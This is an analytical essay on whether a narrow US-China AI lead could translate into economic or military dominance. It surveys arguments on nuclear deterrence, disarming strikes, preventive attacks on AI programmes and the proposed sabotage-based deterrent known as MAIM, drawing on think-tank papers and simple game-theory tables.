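Growth in benchmark scores or time horizons is not the same as growth in power. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. If time horizons doubled every four months, a country eight months behind would have AI that could complete tasks a quarter as long, but this would not make its income or army a quarter the size of its rival's.

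Time horizons can also grow without limit while AI remains weak in other ways. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system made no mistakes on the kinds of task tested. It might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly steadily in Elo points, the usual rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A ratio of 64 on one scale can be a difference of six points on another, so none of the ratios in this section measures how much stronger one country is than the other.

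To turn capable AI into power, a country first needs enough chips to run many copies of it. If AI labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency doubles every 12 months, a country with a six-month lead and nine times as many chips as its rival has about 13 times as much AI labour. If efficiency doubles every month, the same country has 576 times as much.

Theft could remove the part of this advantage that comes from better models. A follower that stole the leader's newest system would cut the ratio to nine in both cases, so theft matters far more in a fast takeoff. But if the leader's AI doubles in capability every month, a stolen model is half as capable as the newest one a month later. To keep up, the follower has to steal again or use the stolen system for its own research. Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that China could use a stolen system this way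 and, by taking fewer precautions, reach superintelligence first.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect technology to spread. OpenAI made similar systems much easier for others to build when it announced its o1 model with a chart showing that the model did better when it had more computation to answer with. Rivals can train on the output of any model a company sells access to, and they can take apart any chip or robot they can buy. In the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader replies that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. That may be right about spying, but a company that sold its AI's services would still expose the AI to copying.

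National income would grow more slowly than AI labour because it also depends on machines and raw materials. In Forethought's model, a larger economy grows faster once AI can supply both mental and physical labour, so the largest could eventually produce nearly everything. But countries that trade freely grow together as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other three-quarters could outgrow it by trading with each other. To outgrow them, the United States would first need to produce more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. Forethought thinks this plausible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

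Getting past half might require trade that also spreads the technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell their services to them. An American system might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, and Germany would then have the robots. If Washington forbade such sales, the United States would give up a lot of income. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

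### From designs to weapons

Weapons take longer still, because factories have to build them. Forethought estimated that the world's stock of factories and machines could double in about a year soon after AGI, though it now thinks faster growth is more plausible if an explosion in AI software comes first. If industry doubles every 12 months, a country that starts expanding six months before its rival multiplies its output relative to the rival's by 1.4. A rival that started with twice as many suitable factories would still produce more. Takeoff could therefore leave one country far ahead in designing weapons and the other ahead in making them.

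Armed forces then have to buy the weapons, train people to use them and change how they fight. If this takes both countries two years, it postpones the gap but doesn't remove it. In the example that levels off, the leader's 64-fold advantage appears in the laboratory in month 6 and would reach its forces around month 30. The follower could use the delay to copy the designs or look for countermeasures, but also to consider a preventive attack.

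*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability extremely rapidly. If the improvement were gradual, other states could develop their own systems and keep rough parity. Such rapid improvement is less likely the longer it takes to bring advances from the laboratory to the battlefield.

Hacking avoids most of those steps, since an attack needs no new factory and few soldiers. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid takeoff, perhaps because the first superintelligent systems could disable a rival's armed forces by hacking before the leader had deployed those systems widely. This is his most plausible route from a short lead to military power. But the attack would have to work the first time against systems the attacker could not fully test, and Katzke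 and Futerman add that it would have to leave the rival unable to threaten nuclear retaliation.

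## Whether nuclear deterrence would survive a large AI lead

If China could still destroy American cities after an American attack, even a very large American lead in AI would barely change what the United States could take from China by force. War would be so destructive for both countries that Fearon's condition for preventive war would almost never hold. The dispute over parity and preponderance would then matter mainly for smaller conflicts. But if a large enough lead could protect American cities from retaliation, China would have good reason to fear subjugation as it fell behind.

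### Mutual vulnerability

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack for it to devastate the attacker in return. Two states that both have one are mutually vulnerable, because each can destroy the other's cities and neither can prevent this by attacking first. The number of warheads each side owns matters much less than the number that would survive. The United States spreads its weapons between silos, bombers and submarines. Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that move around the country. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say deterrence played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war.

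Fearon applied this reasoning to AI in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. Following Thomas Schelling, he holds that nuclear weapons changed politics because they let an attacker strike a country's people without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces compared with its enemy's, which in turn depended on its population and economy. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population about 7 per cent the size of America's and 2 per cent the size of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. America's enormous advantage in warheads hasn't enabled it to stop the North Korean nuclear programme.

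Fearon compares intense conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a richer one. By this reasoning, even a state that AI had made several times richer than a nuclear rival, with far better drones, could not safely invade that rival.

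### Why a disarming strike is so hard

To escape mutual vulnerability, a state would have to destroy its rival's weapons before the rival could launch them, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon doubts that AGI, a term he uses to include superintelligence, could make either possible.

His main reason is that too many things would need to work at once. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores almost simultaneously, using huge numbers of sensors, missiles and people. The table shows the arithmetic for a hypothetical rival with 100 separate weapons, assuming the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independent of the others.

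| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 | 0.003 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.01 | 99 per cent |

Missile defence would help the attacker. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the weapons, followed by defences that stopped 80 per cent of the rest, would do as well as a strike that destroyed 99 per cent. Failures would tend to happen together. If one piece of software tracked every submarine, it might find them all or, because of a single flaw, miss most of them. Complete success and disastrous failure are therefore both more likely than the table implies.

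Nobody could know in advance whether a disarming strike on China would succeed. An air force can test one missile, but it can't rehearse a simultaneous attack on every real Chinese submarine and launcher. Fearon argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the attack's chance of success, because its simulations would rest on assumptions that no one had been able to check.

The defender can also make itself harder to predict. In Fearon's example, a general chooses between several plans by tossing a coin in private. No AI, however clever, would have the information to know the result before the order goes out. A government could decide where to move its launchers in the same way. It could also build decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and protect its messages with printed tables of random codes. Even a successful cyberattack on the command systems would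 probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

A state could still deliver nuclear warheads in other ways if its rival had a perfect missile shield. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could use the same routes to hide small nuclear devices in a rival's cities. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find anywhere in the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Some of these options would be dangerous. Police might discover a hidden warhead, or thieves might steal it, and either could start a war.

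Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). An attacker would need to combine faint and conflicting signals from many sensors into one picture of where everything is, a problem engineers call sensor fusion. According to Fearon, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to show that this problem may be intractable for any computer, even a quantum one. Geist also expects AI to help the hiding side by designing better deceptions. His intractability claim may be too strong, since such results often concern the hardest versions of a problem and a real attacker might face an easier one.

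### Submarines, mobile missiles and missile defence

In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, went through the parts of a nuclear arsenal one by one. They think AI could help an attacker against most of them, but probably not enough to make a disarming strike worth the risk.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend mostly on sound, across tens of millions of square miles of increasingly noisy ocean. Some nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellite images of wakes and fleets of underwater drones. But most drones have limited endurance, and many of the sensors would have to sit in contested waters, where a rival could sabotage them. A navy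 can also play recordings of a submarine to create false targets. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

The Cold War gives some reason for doubt. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. China's submarines also have to pass the island chain from Japan to the Philippines to reach the open Pacific, although China can try to protect them closer to home instead.

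Mobile launchers look more exposed. The United States probably collects more satellite and signals data than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding known objects in large collections of images. In most unclassified studies, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area would also reduce the number of warheads the attacker needs. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and launchers that drive faster.

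American missile defences could probably stop a single long-range missile, but not a barrage. They would have less than 30 minutes to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and to tell warheads from decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might be able to stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

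He considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. An attack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to hunt down the defender's weapons. Some countries have prepared for this. British submarines carry a letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed Britain, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles automatically if its leaders were dead.

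### The case that a large lead could break deterrence

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome these obstacles. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the possibility just as seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Rendall and colleagues cite both works for the worry that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

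Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive enough advantage to break nuclear deterrence. If superintelligence could disarm China, China would have a strong reason to stop the United States from building it, and if it couldn't, reaching it first would be worth much less. A government therefore can't consistently cite a decisive advantage as its reason to race while dismissing the risk that the race will lead to war.

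Pimpale (2026) makes a more concrete argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks disarming strikes have been impractical because they cost too much, not because physics rules them out. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country building missile defences must spend ten times as much as its attacker. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI, while its rival's costs stayed the same. The leader could then afford radar satellites to spot submarines by their wakes, underwater drones to follow them and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He also thinks accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands, which would weaken leaders' moral objections to launching one.

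His own figures suggest that the advantage would be harder to reverse than this implies. In his example, interceptors become worth building when their price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only bring an interceptor's price down to that of the missile, before counting decoys or the need to fire several interceptors at each target.

Even a tenfold reduction in cost would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two space-launch companies to show how much of the industry's spending pays for intellectual work. Research, administration and sales make up about half of spending at one company and 70 per cent at the other. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The remaining spending includes materials and hands-on assembly, which AI couldn't reduce as easily without better robots. But Pimpale argues that the price of bought-in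 parts also includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

### Judging superintelligence from below

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, raise the more fundamental objection that people may be unable to judge what superintelligence could do. People speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon doubts the value of defining something that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. For example, viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

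This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that deterrence would hold, but it isn't evidence that deterrence would fail. It also weakens some of Fearon's points more than others. An AI that lacks the necessary information can't work out the result of a private coin toss, however intelligent it is, but Fearon's confidence that governments can isolate their command systems depends much more on present experience. He accepts that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat his argument.

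The comparison with gorillas also fits a large gap better than a near-tie. If China's best systems were only slightly less capable than America's, Chinese officials could use them to look for weaknesses in their own forces. But in a fast takeoff, a lag of a few months could leave China with a large gap in capability.

Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. If the system were far more intelligent than the president's advisers, they might be unable to check its reasoning, and acting on its claim would mean firing hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. Leaders also have political and moral reasons to hold back. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the years when no other country had the bomb.

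### Partial success and brief windows

An attacker might not need to destroy every enemy weapon. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be worth little, since the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long instead pursued damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. AI could help with damage limitation long before it made a perfect strike possible. A president who expected to lose two cities would still be very unlikely to start a nuclear war in peacetime, but might take more risks in a crisis, and Chinese leaders would have to allow for that.

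Whether the weaker state could restore its deterrent depends on how quickly it can adapt relative to improvements in its rival's AI. If it is too slow, Winter-Levy expects dangerous periods in which its forces are vulnerable. Some threats would give plenty of warning, because satellites, underwater sensors and interceptors take years to build and a rival can see them. But China might not notice if the United States developed better software for analysing the data it already collects.

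China's mobile launchers are more likely than its submarines to become vulnerable without warning. Netting and decoys would help protect them even if China had much weaker AI, but its leaders would have to know they needed more netting and decoys. The American armed forces might take years to trust a breakthrough, even if they learned of it in a day.

### What nuclear weapons don't deter

Fearon's argument is strongest in the case of conquest. A nuclear threat is believable when a state's survival is at stake, but much less believable as a response to lost export markets or a propaganda campaign.

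| What a state with a large AI lead might do | How well nuclear weapons deter it |
|---|---|
| Invade its rival or overthrow its rival's government by force | Very well, if the second strike is secure |
| Seize disputed territory | It depends on which side cares more |
| Demand concessions under threat of sanctions or cyberattacks | Well on vital interests, poorly on others |
| Outgrow its rival and take over its influence | Hardly at all, since there is no attack to answer |
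| Use AI propaganda to turn people against their government | Poorly, since the source and the damage are hard to prove |

The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, by Winter-Levy's estimate, but they can do little to coerce it on issues it cares about. This should reassure a Chinese government that fears conquest, though it would be much less comforting to one that wants influence. North Korea has kept its independence but has almost no say in the rules of world trade or technology. If China fell equally far behind, it might be safe from invasion while the United States decided those rules without it. Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than its rank, and Organski thought great powers fought largely over rank.

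Subversion could weaken a government without an invasion. Fearon expects AI to make propaganda more effective, though he thinks it would increase distrust and division rather than produce mass obedience. He is less worried about a great power using AI to conquer another than about individuals and small groups using it to make biological weapons. Washington and Beijing have a common interest in preventing that.

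Nuclear deterrence may also make smaller conflicts more likely. In 1965 Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If two rivals are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight limited wars or arm the other's enemies. This effect is limited, because the more likely a small clash is to escalate, the more the fear of nuclear war discourages it.

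Robert Rauchhaus found some statistical support for the stability-instability paradox in 2009. When both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, they were much less likely to go to war but more likely to have low-level conflicts. When only one had them, war was more likely. Few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, so the evidence is thin. If the pattern holds for AI, a secure deterrent might encourage covert attacks on a rival's data centres, whereas an AI lead that neutralised the deterrent would make open war more likely.

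### Fear of losing a sound deterrent

Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than the state of the technology. China's leaders could think they were about to lose their second-strike capability even if it were secure. American officials could not easily reassure them, because proving the limits of American AI would mean revealing much about its capabilities.

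A worried government can protect its weapons in ways that make accidents more likely. It can drive its mobile launchers faster, communicate with them less often, or let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire. It can also plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, which leaves only minutes to discover a false alarm. Pimpale expects governments to start taking these precautions before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors he describes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that beliefs about technological progress can affect how much risk countries accept when they add AI to their nuclear forces.

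The United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their nuclear arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence, according to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026). Some of the new weapons are smaller and meant for regional wars, and leaders might be more willing to use them.

In a crisis, the fear of a first strike can spread from one side to the other. Suppose a country would lose 100 if its rival struck first, 80 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither did. A leader who wanted only to limit those losses would strike first if he thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 80 per cent. If AI reduced the loss from striking first to 30, that threshold would fall to 30 per cent. His rival could work this out and would then have more reason to expect an attack, and therefore to strike first.

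Fearon thinks that mutual fear in a crisis is a more likely cause of nuclear war than a deliberate disarming strike in peacetime. A near-tie in AI would reduce that fear a little, because each country could use its own systems to test its defences. A Chinese government that expected to fall far behind might start taking risky precautions years before the United States could carry out a disarming strike, and might do so even if the United States never gained that ability.

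## Whether either state would attack to stop the other's AI programme

A government that feared falling behind could attack its rival's AI programme without attacking its nuclear forces. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, counts cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and coercive threats as "preventive attacks", along with missile strikes, if they aim to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict or to remove a threat altogether. The target could be a data centre, a chip factory, a power supply, the models themselves or the people who build them. An untraceable cyberattack and a bombardment that starts a general war both fit this definition, but the first is much easier to imagine.

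### When leaders would consider an attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI would tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. In their framework, leaders consider what kind of shift in power they expect, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Conflict here includes the case where the rival grows stronger and then makes excessive demands without fighting.

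Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes their view that war is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has less reason to think it will stay behind, and the risk falls.

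Their four considerations suggest why a monopolist might be more likely to attack. A country that already has AGI knows the technology works and has some idea of what a rival could do with it. It may also have AI-designed weapons or hacking tools that make an attack easier and more likely to succeed. A country trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, with weaker tools, against a rival that may be about to become much stronger.

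This finding is about which attack is more likely, not how likely either is. It would be correct if the chance of an attack to prevent a monopoly were 1 per cent and the chance of one to preserve it were 3 per cent, but both attacks would still be improbable. The timing also differs, because leaders might be tempted to attack to prevent a monopoly for years before AGI arrives, but can only want to preserve one afterwards.

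### What a near-tie changes

In a near-tie, the monopoly would be short. If China were six months behind when an American company built AGI, the monopoly would last about six months unless the United States acted to prolong it. Officials would first have to satisfy themselves that the system was AGI, then choose targets, plan an attack and persuade the president. If that took four months, the attack would protect an advantage with only two months left. Chinese spies might have copied the system by then, and an attack on data centres would not undo the theft.

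But an attack could also lengthen a short monopoly, and the value of the extra time depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose China is two months behind, and an attack would set it back another six. If AI capability doubles every year, the attack raises the ratio of American to Chinese capability from 1.1 to 1.6. If capability doubles every month, the ratio rises from 4 to 256. A government would therefore be risking war for very little in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it might think the attack would decide the contest. It would also have only weeks to make that decision.

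Retaliation would often cancel the gain from an attack. If the United States set China's programme back six months and China did the same in return, the two countries would be as close as before, and both would have lost some of their investment. Any companies near the frontier in other countries would have gained on both. For an attack to seem worthwhile, the leader in a near-tie would therefore need to believe that its rival couldn't retaliate effectively.

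A country that expects to lose permanently sees the same exchange differently, because any delay postpones its defeat. Mueller compares the trade to giving up a rook in chess to take the opponent's queen. If China had a small AI programme and the United States had a large one that was about to win, China might accept the loss of its own programme to cripple the American one. Threatening to destroy Chinese data centres would then not be enough to deter China from attacking American ones.

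Whether the trailing state wants to attack depends on whether it still hopes to win the race. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can race to superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power war only if its adversaries don't understand the technology's importance, if it can keep the work secret, or if its adversaries believe they can win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale. A near-tie meets the last condition until one country visibly pulls ahead, which is also when the motive for preventive war is strongest.

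China's leaders might not need to win the race to feel secure. Mueller suggests that they might follow the Americans to AGI and expect to put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system owned by a private company. If China planned to follow, it would want to steal American research, and an attack would destroy the work it hoped to copy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says most reports agree that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Both points count against a Chinese attack in the near future. They would count for less if American AI began to improve too fast for anyone to follow.

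The table applies Burdette and Demelash's four considerations to a near-tie.

| What leaders consider | In a lasting near-tie | In a near-tie that is about to end |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Small or temporary | Large and perhaps permanent |
| How well an attack would work | It gains a few months at most | A few months could decide the outcome |
| The cost of an attack | High, since the rival can answer in kind | High, but perhaps less than the cost of losing |
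| Whether conflict is coming anyway | Depends on the wider relationship | Leaders may fear demands they could not refuse |

By this reasoning, a lasting near-tie weakens the wish to preserve a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely motive, because neither state has much of a monopoly to preserve. Each could still want to stop the other from gaining one. Rendall and colleagues think that governments might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if it were evident that the rival's best AI systems had entered an intelligence explosion.

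### What governments have done before

The closest precedents concern nuclear weapons, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting the bomb. Some American officers and officials called for preventive war against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and early 1950s. When the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in 1950 that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace, the Truman administration disowned the remark. The American monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence had expected. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and shortly before learning of the test, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against China's programme,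 but Khrushchev showed no interest. The next year President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its first bomb that October.

When the United States decided not to attack the Soviet nuclear programme in 1949 and China's in 1964, it was far stronger in nuclear weapons than it is ever likely to be in AI during a near-tie. It held back partly because an attack might only have delayed the rival programme, and partly because the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. Governments have been more willing to attack weaker states. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike China, none of those three countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the decisions of 1949 and 1964 are a better guide to American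 behaviour than the attack on Iraq.

The comparison has limits. A Chinese bomb threatened the United States, but nobody thought it would let China disarm every other country. If leaders believed superintelligence would let a rival do that, they might accept risks that Truman and Johnson refused. AI programmes also offer more targets for covert attack, so a government would have options between doing nothing and bombing.

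Some American analysts want the option of open force as well. Stokes has argued that if a surprise breakthrough put China about to reach AGI first, or if China had already reached it, the American government should consider extreme measures. These include military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China had finished it. Government agencies would have to work out in advance which sites to hit, with which weapons, and at what risk of escalation. This proposal is not American policy. It also concerns a case that Burdette and Demelash think less likely to lead to war: an attack to prevent a rival's monopoly or to break a new one.

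In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack shows that a state at war may treat commercial data centres as military targets. It is weak evidence of whether a state at peace would start a war to destroy them, and neither Gulf country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. As Mueller points out, an American or Chinese AI site could also be attacked in a war that began over something else, such as Taiwan.

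### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They claim that a rival's bid for AI dominance endangers other states either way, because the rival may lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. States will therefore disable a threatening project before it finishes, whether by covertly interfering with a model's training, physically damaging a data centre or something in between. Knowing this, no state will bid for dominance. They call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

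"Superintelligence Strategy" presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) partly as a description of a situation the United States and China are already approaching. MAIM is one of three parts of the paper's strategy. The other two are keeping dangerous AI capabilities and advanced chips away from terrorists and other reckless actors, and staying competitive enough not to depend on a rival's restraint.

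Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state from racing depends on how often sabotage would work. Suppose a state values winning the AI race at 100 and sharing the lead at 50. If it races without interference, its expected payoff is 80. If a rival successfully sabotages the attempt, its payoff is 20. Racing is worth less than sharing only if sabotage succeeds more than half the time. If the state expected sabotage to fail three times out of four, racing would be worth 65, so it would race.

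This threat could make the United States give up a bid for superintelligence only if China believed that American superintelligence would leave China powerless. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China will follow American progress closely, because it has capable spies and American AI projects probably won't be secure enough to keep them out. China should therefore judge the real danger fairly accurately. But the paper also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. If they remained sceptical and were wrong, China might see what American laboratories were doing and still not make the threat in time.

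### Why critics doubt the threat

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, reject MAIM as a basis for stability, and Mazarr has since restated their case. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of attack isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. A threatened state might also race faster, because it could block an attack if it reached superintelligence beforehand.

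Their most serious worry is that governments would believe the doctrine anyway. Each side would study the other's laboratories with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and any misreading could set off a war. This worry is compatible with the claim that the threat isn't credible if leaders are poor judges of what their attack would achieve. A government that cannot destroy its rival's programme has little reason to try, but one that overestimates its chances might launch a limited strike that fails to stop the programme and still starts a war.

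Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence rested on secure second strikes, whereas under MAIM each side stands ready to attack first. The similarity of its name to mutual assured destruction is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

Other critics focus on the missing threshold. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that AI progress is much harder to observe than a missile launch, and that a sudden advance could leave a rival too little time to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, was more sympathetic to deterrence, but argued that the threshold would have to be clearer than the start of a self-improvement loop and come earlier in development. An earlier threshold gives a rival more time to act, but requires it to threaten war over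 work that may be harmless.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in a later essay. Patell and Guest quote them as saying that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. If that is true, a government will be tempted to sabotage its rival whether or not it accepts MAIM as a doctrine. This is a fair answer to critics who treat MAIM only as a policy that states could decline to adopt, but it doesn't address the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress.

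The critics' case also relies on superintelligence arriving gradually. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and a usable product. There would then be no single moment when one country could seize control or the other would be forced to strike, which would weaken both MAIM and the fear that leads people to support it. He may be right that change will be gradual in factories and armies, but the length of a takeoff inside the laboratories is much less certain. He accepts that stability could break down if there were a single profound threshold.

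### A game in which both sides sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough, but in the game-theory models in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China carry it out. The first model is a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Economic growth is highest when both states cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

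The payoffs below are invented to show the logic, with America's payoff first.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| America sabotages | 12, 1 | 5, 5 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 12 by sabotaging and 10 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 5 by sabotaging and 1 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by sabotaging in either case. The same is true of China, so both sabotage and each gets 5.

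The game changes if a state identified as the saboteur faces sanctions or a counterattack that lower its payoff by 6. If the chance of being traced is above one in three, sabotaging a rival that holds back is worth less than the 10 a state would get by also holding back. At a chance of one in two, sabotage is worth 9, and two states that trust each other to hold back will both do so. But mutual sabotage remains stable too, since a state that expects an attack still does better by attacking (2) than by holding back (1). Better ways of tracing attacks would help, but they could not guarantee restraint between governments that already expected to be attacked.

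Root makes the basic game more realistic by adding "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes instability worse. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish betrayal later. Perhaps it helps less when one player may win the whole contest before the other can punish it. Root's last extension adds dangers that both states share, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others. These could create conditions for the two states to cooperate against proliferation. The outcomes of games like this depend on payoffs that the modeller has to assume, and much of the dispute over AI is about what those payoffs are.

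### What leaders believe

Because nobody knows the payoffs, leaders will act on their beliefs. Mueller says an AI race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a new reason to use force, such as fear or overconfidence, and they decided that force was a good response. Deterrence works by influencing that decision, which is why he treats leaders' beliefs as more important than the technology. He notes that clever and reasonably well-informed leaders have often made poor decisions about war.

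RAND, the American research organisation that published Mueller's chapter, has had experts make such a decision in an exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

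Participants had to judge whether either technical claim was true, and their advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who thought it would give the first country a lasting advantage took more seriously the options that could help American AI but endanger stability with China. They wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who put safety first would give up some of the American advantage for an entente with China. In 2024, Amodei had used "entente" for a coalition that would exclude China until it accepted the coalition's terms.

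Participants who faced the same reports disagreed about how much to risk because they disagreed about how large and lasting a first-mover advantage would be. This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument well, but the participants didn't bear the consequences of their advice, and six runs can't show how often a president would choose force.

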